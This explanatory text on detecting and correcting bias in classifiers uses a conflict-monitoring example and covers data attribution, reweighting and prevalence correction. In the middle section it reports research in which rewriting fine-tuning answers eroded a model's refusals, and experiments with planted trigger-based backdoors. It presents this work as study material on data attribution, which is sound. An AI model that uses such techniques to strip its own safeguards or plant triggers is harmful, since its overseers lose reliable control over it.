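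No classifier can satisfy every criterion, so the choice of criterion should depend on how the classifier will be used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal miss rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false alarm rates for decisions to detain people, and calibration for a score that a doctor interprets. If the monitoring group uses its classifier to pick reports for investigators to read, equal miss rates matter most, because nobody will review an attack that the classifier missed. If the group publicly accuses a military unit based on the output, the classifier needs high precision for every unit.

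For published totals to be accurate, misses and false alarms should cancel out for each side. They do in the table, where the classifier counts 320 + 80 = 400 army attacks and 160 + 40 = 200 rebel attacks, both correct. If the group lowered the army's false alarm rate to 5% to match the rebels', and the miss rate stayed at 20%, the classifier would count 320 + 30 = 350 army attacks, while the rebels' total would remain correct. Equalising the error rates would therefore bias the totals in the army's favour. When the errors don't cancel out, the group can correct the totals afterwards if it knows the error rates.

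### When the test labels have the same bias

All these error rates measure disagreement with the test labels. If the coders who overlooked many army attacks had also labelled the test set, a perfect classifier would appear to raise false alarms on 21% of the army reports not labelled as attacks and 6% of the equivalent rebel reports.

The adapted models learned from ACLED's labels, and Muki and Owolabi tested them against ACLED's labels, so their accuracy measures only how well they reproduce ACLED's decisions. ACLED checks its records in several stages, but the records still depend on what sources reported. If every source repeated the army's claim that the dead were fighters, ACLED may have recorded a massacre as a battle, and a model that labels it a battle will count as correct. Some of Gemma's 62 apparent errors could likewise be correct.

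Rereading the apparent errors is the check that takes the least work. Hartmann and colleagues reread 2,014 of them. Depending on the service, they judged that 7% to 12% of the apparent misses were not hateful and that 2% to 13% of the apparent false alarms were hateful. They were unsure about a further 9% to 18%. But this check finds wrong labels only where the classifier's output differs from the label, so the monitoring group should also reread a random sample of the other reports.

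Counterfactual tests don't need labels, because they compare a classifier's outputs with each other. If the classifier has learned to discount attacks by soldiers, swapping the actors in the text can reveal this even when the test labels contain the same bias. But the swap leaves proxies such as "checkpoint" in place, and it can't detect an error that affects both sides equally or show which of the two outputs is right.

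To settle that, the group needs evidence that did not shape the original labels. When the question is about meaning, the people concerned can supply that evidence. For *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) had 175 disabled people in the United States and India rate social media comments from 0 to 10 for ableism, meaning prejudice against disabled people. On the comments classed as ableist, the Indian participants' ratings averaged 7.0 and the Americans' 6.5, while GPT-4o's averaged 9.0 and those of Airavata, an Indian model, averaged 4.0. All eight models in the study rated the same comments as less ableist in Hindi than in English. Compared with the participants' ratings, GPT-4o's were too high and Airavata's too low, but the two countries' ratings also differed, so a tester still has to choose whose judgement to use.

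When the question is factual, the group can check the classifier against investigators' interviews, hospital records, court findings or satellite images. Suppose interviews have confirmed 100 attacks on civilians by the army and 100 by rebels, all of which also appear in the group's news reports. If the classifier marks 60 of the army's attacks and 88 of the rebels', its miss rates are 40% and 12%. That is a gap of 28 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points, and it could exist even if the original test showed no gap. The true miss rates may be higher if investigators mostly reach well-known attacks. Because the list contains only attacks, the group would need a similar list of confirmed battles to measure false alarms.

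## Tracing a bias to its training data and repairing it

The interview check showed that the monitoring group's classifier missed 40% of the army's attacks and 12% of the rebels'. The group has to find out why before it changes anything, because each repair works for only some causes. If the coders mislabelled army attacks, adding more reports labelled by the same coders won't help. If the labels are right but no source covers the districts where the army operates, relabelling would waste money.

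To look for the cause, the group can retrain the classifier without one source, search the training text for the suspect association, or estimate how much each training item influenced the result.

### Retraining without one source

The most direct test is to remove a source, train again and see whether the gap shrinks. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, define the effect of a set of training items S on a test item as

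effect of S = (loss on the test item after training without S) − (loss after training with S)

The same subtraction works for other measures, so the group can use the gap between the two miss rates instead of the loss.

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 reports on state forces come from the national news agency. The coders recorded attacks in 60 of these and in 180 of the other 500, giving the 24% in the earlier example. When the group retrains the model without the agency's reports, the average output for state forces rises from 24% to 36%, and the gap with the rebels disappears.

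This points to the agency but doesn't show what is wrong. The agency might cover quieter districts, in which case 12% could be correct, so the group has to reread a random sample of its reports. If 40% of the sampled reports describe attacks, the coders missed 140 of the 200 attacks that the agency reported. The group should then relabel the agency's reports and keep them, because the agency may be the only source for some districts.

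Removing a source also makes the training set smaller, so the group should compare the result with runs that leave out the same number of random reports, again using several random seeds for each. Removing one source may change very little if another has the same slant, for example if the agency and the state broadcaster print the same press releases. Testing every combination of ten sources would take 1,023 runs, so the group should first use its overlap check to find sources that copy each other and remove those together.

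Retraining a pretrained model takes much more compute than retraining a small classifier. Yahia and colleagues could compare data recipes only because other researchers had already trained a model on each one.

### Searching the training text

A text search of the training data takes seconds. BM25, a standard method, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. For queries, the group could use the reports of army attacks that its classifier missed. If the search returns dozens of training reports that contain "terrorists neutralised" and carry the label "battle", the group has found a likely cause of the errors.

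The associations a model learns don't always match the text, however. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compares the associations of ClinicalBERT, a model trained on hospital notes, with word frequencies in those notes. Of 32 significant associations between patients' ethnicity and descriptive language, 21 contradicted the frequencies, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. The audit concludes that the model generated most of this bias itself. But ClinicalBERT was trained on other text before the hospital notes, so some of the associations may have come from there. Either way, searching the notes would have misled an investigator.

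A search can also return texts that only look relevant. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained nine language models on invented encyclopedia articles and then searched for the article that supported each answer. Some of the articles were decoys on the same topic with the crucial fact removed. The best search method had a recall of 37% within its first ten results, compared with 52% for a scoring model trained for the task.

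### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the model's behaviour would change if one training item counted slightly more. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the formula as

influence of item z on behaviour f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and f is whatever the investigator wants to explain, such as the output for reports on the army. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) describes how the loss on item z changes with each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total loss curves as the parameters change. Together with the minus sign, these two give the distance and direction in which the item would move the parameters. The last gradient, ∇f(θ), converts that movement into a change in behaviour. In words,

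influence = (how far the item moves the parameters) × (how much that movement changes the behaviour)

Take a model with one parameter, its output θ for every report on state forces, and let training minimise the average squared loss on the 1,000 reports. For a report with label y, the gradient of the loss is 2(θ − y). H is 2, and because f is simply θ, its gradient is 1. The influence is therefore −1 × ½ × 2(θ − y), or

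influence = y − θ

At θ = 0.24, a report labelled as an attack has an influence of 0.76, and a report labelled "no" has an influence of −0.24. Deleting one of 1,000 reports changes the output by about −1/1,000 of that report's influence, so deleting a report labelled "no" should raise the output from 0.24 to 0.24024. Retraining without that report gives 240/999, which also rounds to 0.24024.

But all 760 "no" labels get the same score, although 160 are wrong and 600 are right. A low score identifies items that push the output down, whether or not their labels are wrong. The estimate also becomes less accurate when many items change at once. The estimated output after deleting all 160 wrong labels is 27.8%, while retraining without them gives 240/840, or 28.6%. Both are well below the true 40%, which the group can reach only by correcting the 160 labels.

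With more features, a wrongly labelled report can stand out because it resembles others with the opposite label. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) trained a small network to distinguish handwritten fours from nines after relabelling 20% of the nines as fours. They scored each training image by its average influence on the test images that the network got wrong. At one cut-off, they flagged almost 90% of the false labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones.

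They then repeated the test on chest X-rays, changing 20% of the positive labels for one condition to negative, an error similar to a coder overlooking attacks. The false labels again tended to have higher scores, but so did many correct ones. Of the ten training images that contributed most to the misclassification of one X-ray, only three had false labels. Because this network was larger, the researchers had to calculate H for the last layer alone, which may have weakened the result.

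Their method starts from errors on the test set. If the group's test labels contain the coders' bias, the method will attribute errors to the training reports that led the classifier to mark army attacks correctly.

The choice of f also makes a large difference. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 20% of 45,000 training pictures random wrong labels and used 5,000 pictures with verified labels as a reference. Of the tenth of pictures that each gradient-based method ranked as most harmful, 39% to 83% had wrong labels, depending on the method and on how the researchers measured the model's behaviour. For one method, deleting that tenth raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when f was the score for the correct category, but by only 1.1 points when f was the loss, the usual choice.

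The monitoring group should therefore choose an f close to the bias it wants to explain, such as the difference in output between army and rebel versions of the same report. It should also expect lower success rates, because coders who consistently accept the army's account produce wrong labels that agree with one another, whereas random errors conflict with the labels around them.

Influence can also help someone who disputes a single classification. In linear regression, every prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ wᵢyᵢ, so the labels with the largest weights affect it most. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, use this as a guide to rank the training labels for a neural network, then flip the highest-ranked labels one at a time and retrain until the prediction for the disputed case changes.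 On more than 1,100 cases from seven datasets, the method flipped only a small part of the training labels. Influential labels aren't necessarily wrong, but if five of them decide whether the classifier calls a killing an attack or a battle, an analyst can read those five reports to check them.

### Whether changing the data has the predicted effect

An influence score is a forecast, and recent experiments have tested it by changing the data and retraining. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned four open language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and looked for the examples that most affected how often each model declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, some opposite to the forecast. Rewriting the answers in the same examples changed the behaviour strongly in whichever direction the researchers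 chose.

The same thing happened with refusals of harmful requests. One model initially scored 0.84 on a safety test. Deleting the examples that supposedly taught it to refuse lowered the score only to 0.83, but rewriting their answers so that they complied lowered it to 0.42. Rewriting randomly chosen examples lowered it to 0.63, so about half of the drop came from rewriting itself and the rest from choosing the right examples. In a separate test, rewriting answers to encourage refusal also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

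In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported similar trouble with deletion in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including a liberal lean and friendliness towards the Chinese government. For each behaviour they ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. Only refusals fell reliably. For most of the other behaviours, removing the chosen examples worked no better than removing random ones. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems also showed the liberal lean.

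Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training had already taught the model most of these behaviours and that fine-tuning only brought them out. They used a small sample of the fine-tuning data and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so full-scale training might give different results. Still, a group that fine-tunes a language model shouldn't expect to remove a political slant by deleting a few suspicious examples.

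Deletion worked much better when the cause was a distinct set of items. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then removed 6,000 examples by each of several methods:

| How they chose the examples | Share of bad advice removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
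|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| Classifier on the model's internal activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model that read each example | 97% | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0% |

Influence functions did little better than chance, while a record of each item's source solved the problem completely. In another experiment, Li, Zhao and colleagues planted examples that taught a model to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger appeared in a certain context. When they deleted the tenth of the training set that their best method selected, the attack's success rate fell from 81% to about 5%. The planted examples were again a separate group with a single purpose, whereas the liberal lean apparently had no such source.

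Simple text search sometimes matches or beats the gradient-based methods. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a language model on invented facts and tested how well each method could find the documents that stated them. With one document per fact, a gradient-based method called TRAK found about 90% of the documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%. An influence-function method fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, a text-search method, did well throughout because the facts contained distinctive words.

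The gradient-based methods failed partly because they average over a whole document, in which only a few words state the fact. Log loss makes this worse because a word's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. A word that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore contributes almost nothing, even if it is the one that matters. Yu and colleagues removed the 1 − p factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, the share of documents found rose by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

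Text search did worse in *Influcoder* (2026), which tests methods on 66 facts and 5,473 candidate texts. The text-search method BM25 found 35% of the relevant texts within its first 50 results, while the best gradient-based method found 50% but took 43 minutes. Yu and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons disagreed because their datasets differed in several ways at once. The monitoring group can reasonably begin with a text search, which suits a slant expressed in stock phrases. If the search finds nothing, the group can try a gradient-based method and check the result by retraining.

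### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | What the group would find | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The classifier fails on places or kinds of reports missing from its training set | Add sources and label their reports |
| Categories | Careful coders disagree about the same kinds of cases | Rewrite the definitions, then relabel |
| Labels | Rereading changes more labels for one actor than for the other | Relabel |
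| Pretrained model | The gap changes when the group fine-tunes a different model on the same labels | Use another model, perhaps one adapted to conflict reports, or add training reports that counter the association |
| Threshold | The average scores are right, but the marks are skewed | Reset the threshold, separately for each group if necessary |

A bias can have several causes at once, so the group should fix one at a time and repeat the interview check after each repair. Subtracting the bias from a pretrained model's embeddings isn't in the table because it tends to leave proxies behind.

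### Adding missing sources

To estimate how much new sources would help, the group can train on all but one of its current sources and test on the one left out. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious add-ons to AI agents, does this with a simple text classifier. The F1 score, averaged over the two categories, ranged from 0.33 to 0.73 depending on the held-out source. But malicious items made up 4% of one source and 66% of another, so differences in wording don't explain the whole spread. The group should compare miss rates and false alarm rates for each held-out source, as well as a combined score.

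Adding good data dilutes bad labels without removing them. Suppose the group adds 1,000 reports on state forces from local radio stations. If 40% describe attacks and the coders catch 90% of those, the recorded rate for state forces rises from 24% to 30%, because (240 + 360)/2,000 = 0.30. The agency's mislabelled reports still lower the classifier's output. The group should also include radio reports of both attacks and other events, or the classifier may learn to treat the stations' writing style as a sign of an attack.

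### Swapping details in the training data

Counterfactual data augmentation applies the swap from the counterfactual test to the training data. The group copies each report, swaps soldiers and rebels in the copy, and keeps the original label. Every description then occurs equally often with each actor, so the actor's name no longer predicts the label. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of speech systems, describes a variant that adds a penalty to the loss when the model's outputs for the two versions differ.

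In the biased-coder example, this reduces the weight on the actor's name to zero but doesn't remove the bias. The classifier uses "checkpoint" as a proxy instead, and its average outputs are 27.8% for state reports and 32.2% for rebel reports, the same as when the group deleted the actor. To make the two averages equal, the group would also have to swap "checkpoint", "barracks" and every other word that reveals the actor. Both averages would then be 30%, still below the true 40%, because the copies keep the coders' labels.

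The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* describes a closely similar case. Researchers trying to reduce bias against non-native accents in Dutch converted recordings to new voices, but the conversion left the accent unchanged. This added speakers to an underrepresented group without creating any counterfactuals. In another study the survey covers, recognition improved only for the accents used in augmentation, and one model made more errors on some accents than before.

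The method can work well when the copies change the right feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several ways to stop image classifiers from relying on misleading cues when training data were scarce. Adding counterfactual images to the training set was the most consistently effective. *Labels or Input?* (2025) also reports better F1 scores for detecting hateful memes after adding altered, harmless versions of them, although some of the new data contained errors.

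Some swaps should change the label. HateCheck, a test set for hate speech detectors, has 553 sentence templates that name a group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) counts 132 of these that apply only to certain groups, including 81 about slurs that members of the group have reclaimed. Swapping the group in these templates could turn a friendly remark into an insult. Compiling a list of terms also takes local knowledge. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a list compiled by hand for Dutch society, where some groups on other lists were irrelevant. The monitoring group would likewise need people who know each conflict, and it should again leave out arrests and abductions.

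### Reweighting the labels

Reweighting leaves the texts and labels alone and changes how much each item counts in the loss. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, study a widely used version by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders. Each item gets the weight

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of items that would have this group and label if the two were independent, and the denominator is the actual share. In the biased-coder example, half of the reports are about state forces, and 30% of all reports have the label "attack". Independence would make state attacks 15% of the data, but they are only 12%, so each gets a weight of 0.15/0.12 = 1.25. The full calculation is

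| Reports | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| State forces, labelled as attacks | 240 | 1.25 | 300 |
| State forces, other | 760 | 0.92 | 700 |
| Rebels, labelled as attacks | 360 | 0.83 | 300 |
| Rebels, other | 640 | 1.09 | 700 |

Attacks now make up 30% of the weighted reports for each actor, so a model trained with these weights outputs 30% for both. The model's weights on the actor and on "checkpoint" are both zero, the latter because in this example the word was related to the labels only through the actor. Reweighting does better here than swapping names.

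But the true rate is 40%. Reweighting has raised the output for state forces from 24% to 30%, closer to the true rate, and lowered the output for rebels from 36% to 30%, further from it. The expected total is still 600 attacks instead of the true 800. The group has removed the difference between the actors by spreading the coders' omissions evenly over both.

The formula uses only the recorded labels, so it would have produced the same weights if those labels had been accurate, with true rates of 24% and 36%. Reweighting would then have erased a real difference, exaggerating the army's attacks and understating the rebels'.

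Ionescu and colleagues measured this harm in simulations with accurate labels. In one set-up, a minority made up 20% of the population, and 13.5% of its members were true cases, compared with 10% of everyone else. Reweighting brought the two groups' miss rates closer together, but about three-quarters of that change came from missing more cases in the minority. The minority's miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. The pattern held for six types of classifier. Overall accuracy barely changed, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the harm.

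They also describe the opposite case, in which doctors under-record postpartum depression among minority women because they screen and treat these women less often. Reweighting may partly correct the bias in that case. A builder therefore has to know whether a recorded difference is real before reweighting the data.

### Relabelling a random sample

The group can settle that question by drawing a random sample of 200 reports on each actor and having people relabel them carefully, using other evidence where it exists. If they find about 80 attacks in each set, both true rates are near 40%, give or take 7 points, and the original coders caused most of the difference. If they find about 48 and 72, the difference is real and the group should keep it.

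The sample can also repair labels that nobody has reread. In the example, 160 of the 760 "no" labels on state reports are wrong, or 21%, compared with 40 of the 640 on rebel reports, or 6%. The group can replace the training target of 0 with 0.21 for the first set and 0.06 for the second. The average target becomes 40% for both actors:

(240 + 760 × 0.21)/1,000 ≈ (360 + 640 × 0.06)/1,000 ≈ 0.40

This assumes that errors are spread evenly across the reports on each actor, which isn't true in the news agency example. Of the agency's 440 "no" labels, 140 (32%) are wrong, compared with 6% for the other sources on state forces. A single correction of 0.21 would be too small for the agency and too large for the other sources, so the group would have to relabel enough reports from each to estimate their error rates separately.

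If the group can relabel more reports, it should start with those flagged by influence scores or a text search. It must not use those reports to estimate error rates, because it chose them for looking suspicious. Relabelling fails if the new coders have only the army's version of events. When coders have better evidence, the gains can be large, as they were with the blood tests in Jeong and colleagues' study.

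### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which lets a model do badly on a small group. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

choose θ to minimise the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …

where each L is the average loss on one group. In practice, the program gives every group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses at each training step.

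*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports a test of group DRO on income records, with people divided into six groups by race and by whether they earned more than $50,000. Accuracy on the worst-served group was 8% with ordinary training and 56% with group DRO.

Small groups cause trouble. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) warns that the weights can collapse onto a single hard group. Its training data contained only five scans of women with one type of lung cancer, few enough for a network to memorise. Strong limits on the parameters reduce this risk. Delzer and Bender add that the method requires a group label for every training item, and that there may be too few minority cases left to choose the settings reliably. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026)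 notes that outliers tend to dominate the worst case, and mentions a variant that discards the items with the highest losses.

None of this would help with the biased coders, because group DRO measures the loss against their labels. A model that outputs 24% for state reports and 36% for rebel reports has average log losses of 0.55 and 0.65, because labels nearer to an even split are harder to predict. Group DRO would give the rebel reports more weight because their loss is higher, and nothing in the method would push up the output for state reports. The method suits a group with correct labels that the model has learned badly, such as reports in a rare dialect.

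### Separate thresholds for each group

The group can also leave the model unchanged and alter the score at which it marks a report. If the coders' chance of recording an attack depends only on the actor, the model's score is c × p, where c is that chance and p is the true probability. For state reports c is 0.6, and for rebel reports it is 0.9. To mark every report that is more likely than not to describe an attack, the group should use these thresholds:

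- state forces: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- rebels: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

With a single threshold of 0.5, the system would mark an army attack only if the true probability was at least 83%, but would mark a rebel attack at 56%.

This takes almost no work once a relabelled sample has supplied the values of c, but it fails when c also varies within a group. The coders recorded only 30% of the attacks in the news agency's reports, so if the model can recognise the agency's style, even an agency report that certainly describes an attack scores only 0.30. The system would leave practically every agency report unmarked. Agency reports need a threshold of 0.15, and reports on state forces from other sources need 0.45.

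Separate thresholds also require the actor to be identified, and many reports don't name one. When the items are people, using different thresholds for different ethnic groups may break discrimination law.

Setting thresholds by comparing miss rates introduces another risk. Suppose investigators check every report that the system marks, and for the rest the group relies on the old coders' labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that, when the true label is certain only for selected cases,

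apparent share found = real share found × (real cases / recorded cases)

Suppose each side commits 400 attacks and the classifier finds 300 of them, or 75%. Of the 100 it misses on each side, the coders recorded 60 for the army and 90 for the rebels. The classifier therefore appears to find 83% of the army's attacks (300/360) and 77% of the rebels' (300/390). Equalising these figures would mean raising the army's threshold and missing more of its attacks, even though the classifier had found the same share for both sides. The investigators should therefore also check a random sample of the reports that the system left unmarked.

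## Correcting counts made with a biased classifier

No repair removes every error, but the monitoring group can correct the monthly totals it publishes without knowing which reports the classifier got wrong. It only has to estimate how much the errors raise or lower each total.

### How wrong an uncorrected share can be

In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three open language models with 7 billion parameters (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on tweets that people had already labelled. The models did six tasks: recognising hate speech, offensive language, irony, emotion, sentiment and stance on abortion. Each model did every task with each of four prompts. One prompt gave only the instruction, one stressed safety and fairness, one told the model it was a labelling function, and one let it reason briefly before answering.

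According to the human labels, 67.5% of the abortion tweets opposed abortion. With the plain prompt, Zephyr labeled 27.9% as opposed, and Mistral and Qwen each labeled 43.9%. All three models labeled many of the opposing tweets as having no stance. A researcher who trusted these labels would have wrongly reported that fewer than half of the tweets opposed abortion.

In the hate speech task, the true share was 43.0%:

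| Model | Estimated share | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 43.0% | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Mistral | 75.2% | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen | 70.6% | 6.5% | 53.3% |

Zephyr's estimate is exactly right only because its errors happened to cancel. Of the 500 tweets, 215 were hateful. Zephyr missed 68 of these and wrongly marked 68 others as hateful. If only 10% of the tweets were hateful and Zephyr's error rates stayed the same, the errors would not cancel, and its estimate would be 28%.

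Changing the prompt did not reliably help. Asking for brief reasoning raised Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion from 43.9% to 53.9% but lowered Qwen's to 40.7%. The prompt about safety lowered Mistral's to 37.1%. Asking for reasoning also cut Zephyr's miss rate for hate speech to 20.2%, but raised its estimate of hate speech's share to 47.0%. These figures imply that its misses fell from 68 to about 43 and its false alarms from 68 to about 63. Zephyr made fewer errors of both kinds, but its total became less accurate because the errors no longer cancelled out.

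Kotte suspects that post-training made the models more likely to give socially acceptable answers. The comparison can't establish this, because the three models also differ in their pretraining. The models are small and no longer current, and the stance task covers only one topic, so a group using a newer model has to measure that model's errors. Kotte recommends first labelling at least 50 to 100 items by hand, which is enough to detect an error as large as Mistral's but not to correct it precisely.

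### The prevalence correction

If the group knows both error rates, it can work backwards from the observed share to the true one. Let p be the true share, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. The classifier marks the true cases it doesn't miss, plus its false alarms, so

observed share = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives

p = (observed share − f) / (1 − m − f)

With Mistral's figures for hate speech, this is

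(0.752 − 0.604) / (1 − 0.051 − 0.604) = 0.148/0.345 ≈ 0.43

which is the true share. The match is guaranteed here, because the error rates come from the same 500 tweets. In practice, the group would estimate the rates on a gold sample and apply them to the rest of its collection.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The denominator, 1 − m − f, measures how well the classifier separates the two kinds of item. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that marks items at random, and at 0 the formula has no answer. When the denominator is small, small mistakes in the measured error rates can change the corrected share a lot. If the group had measured Mistral's false alarm rate as 55% instead of 60.4%, the corrected share would have been 51%.

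### When the error rates differ between groups or periods

The prevalence correction assumes that the error rates are the same wherever the group applies it. The interview check found that the monitoring group's classifier missed 40% of the army's attacks and 12% of the rebels'. Suppose that 40% of the reports on each side describe attacks, that the false alarm rate is 5% for both, and that the group corrects both figures with the average miss rate of 26%:

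| | State forces | Rebels |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 40% | 40% |
| Observed share | 27% | 38% |
| Corrected with the average miss rate | 32% | 48% |
| Corrected with each side's own miss rate | 40% | 40% |

The shared correction gets the overall total right, but it widens the false gap between the two sides from 11 points to 16, because it divides each side's figure, and therefore the gap, by 0.69 (1 − 0.26 − 0.05).

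*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this is a general problem. When two groups share one correction but have different error rates, the bias in the comparison grows in proportion to 1/(1 − m − f). In one of Fiedler's simulations, where the classifier was weak and much better on one group than the other, the shared correction did worse than no correction.

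The same thing happened with real data. Fiedler had language models grade the answers that two other models, Gemma and Qwen, gave to exam questions. In biology, one grader's value of 1 − m − f was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. A shared correction there produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was the better one. Fiedler advises estimating 1 − m − f separately for each group and sharing a correction only if the values don't clearly differ. Even then, the corrected estimates can rank two close groups in the wrong order.

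Error rates can also change over time. Suppose attacks make up 4% of all incoming reports, the miss rate is 20% and the false alarm rate is 5%. The classifier marks 8% of reports, and the formula correctly returns 4%. A year later the true share is unchanged, but the false alarm rate has risen to 6%, perhaps because newspapers have started using words like "massacre" in football reports. With the old rates, the formula returns 5.3%, and the group would wrongly announce that attacks had risen by a third. If the false alarm rate had instead fallen to 1%, the formula would return −1.1%, and the group would notice the error because a share can't be negative.

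### Prediction-powered inference

Another method skips the error rates and measures the average error directly. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced it as a way to draw valid conclusions from any model's predictions, with no assumptions about how the model works. The group labels a random gold sample by hand and calculates

corrected share = (share the classifier marks in the whole collection) + (average of hand label minus classifier label in the gold sample)

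In one example, Mistral marks 75.2% of 100,000 tweets as hateful. In a random gold sample of 200 of these tweets, people mark 88 as hateful and Mistral marks 152. Mistral therefore overcounts by 64 tweets, or 32 percentage points, so the corrected share is 75.2 − 32 = 43.2%. This estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the classifier is, because the classifier's error rate in a random sample equals, on average, its error rate in the whole collection.

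That argument fails if the gold sample comes from a different collection. If only 10% of next year's tweets are hateful and Mistral's error rates stay the same, it will mark 64% of them as hateful, an overcount of 54 points. Subtracting last year's overcount of 32 points would leave 32%. The prevalence correction would still return 10%, because it uses only the two error rates from the gold sample. A group can therefore reuse an old gold sample with the prevalence correction if it has good reason to think that only the prevalence has changed, but otherwise it needs a new one.

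### How much precision the classifier adds

A corrected share is still uncertain, because a different gold sample would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference, and the 95% margin of error is about twice as large. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive it for each method. For the basic prediction-powered estimate from a very large collection, it is

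√[ (share of items the classifier gets wrong − overcount²) / (size of the gold sample) ]

Mistral mislabeled 36.6% of the tweets and overestimated the share by 32.2 percentage points. With a gold sample of 200 tweets, the corrected estimate has a standard error of √[(0.366 − 0.322²)/200], or 3.6 points. If the group reported only the share in its 200 hand labels, the standard error would be √(0.43 × 0.57/200), or 3.5 points, so running Mistral on 100,000 tweets made the estimate slightly less precise.

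A tuned version of the method avoids this loss by giving the classifier less influence:

corrected share = (hand-labelled share in the gold sample) + λ × (share the classifier marks in the whole collection − share it marks in the gold sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the classifier. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ and that a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the hand labels alone. For Mistral the best value is about 0.45. This table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, for Mistral and for an imaginary classifier with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%:

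| Method, with 200 hand labels | Mistral | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Prevalence correction | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Basic prediction-powered estimate | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Tuned prediction-powered estimate | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The prevalence correction does so badly with Mistral because the group has to estimate both error rates from the same 200 labels and then divide by 0.345. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this correction is less precise than the basic prediction-powered estimate unless the classifier is perfect.

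*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of hand labels needed falls by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between the classifier's labels and the hand labels. For Mistral, R² is 16%, so about 169 hand labels would be enough where 200 would otherwise be needed. For the better classifier, R² is 73%, so 54 would be enough.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on people's choices between two chatbot answers, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicting the choices. They used human labels for a tenth of the data and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits. In three of the six combinations of model and dataset, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true share. The tuned intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the prevalence correction.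 But the 41 to 49 hand labels in each split would have given an interval of about 25 points on their own, so these models apparently added no precision either.

Newer models have not made hand labels unnecessary. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) used GPT-6-Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 to estimate the share of misinformation in a set of headlines. Its method lets the analyst check the confidence interval after every new hand label and stop once it is narrow enough. Reaching an interval 10 percentage points wide took 616 hand labels, against 742 for the best rival method. Being able to stop at any time requires extra labels. By the usual formula, a group that fixed its sample size in advance would get the same width from about 380 hand labels and no model.

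### Design-based supervised learning

Analysts often put a classifier's labels into a regression to learn what a category is related to, for example whether attacks become more common after observers leave. Labeling errors can distort a regression's results more than they distort a total. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which 90% of the labels were correct, yet the regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

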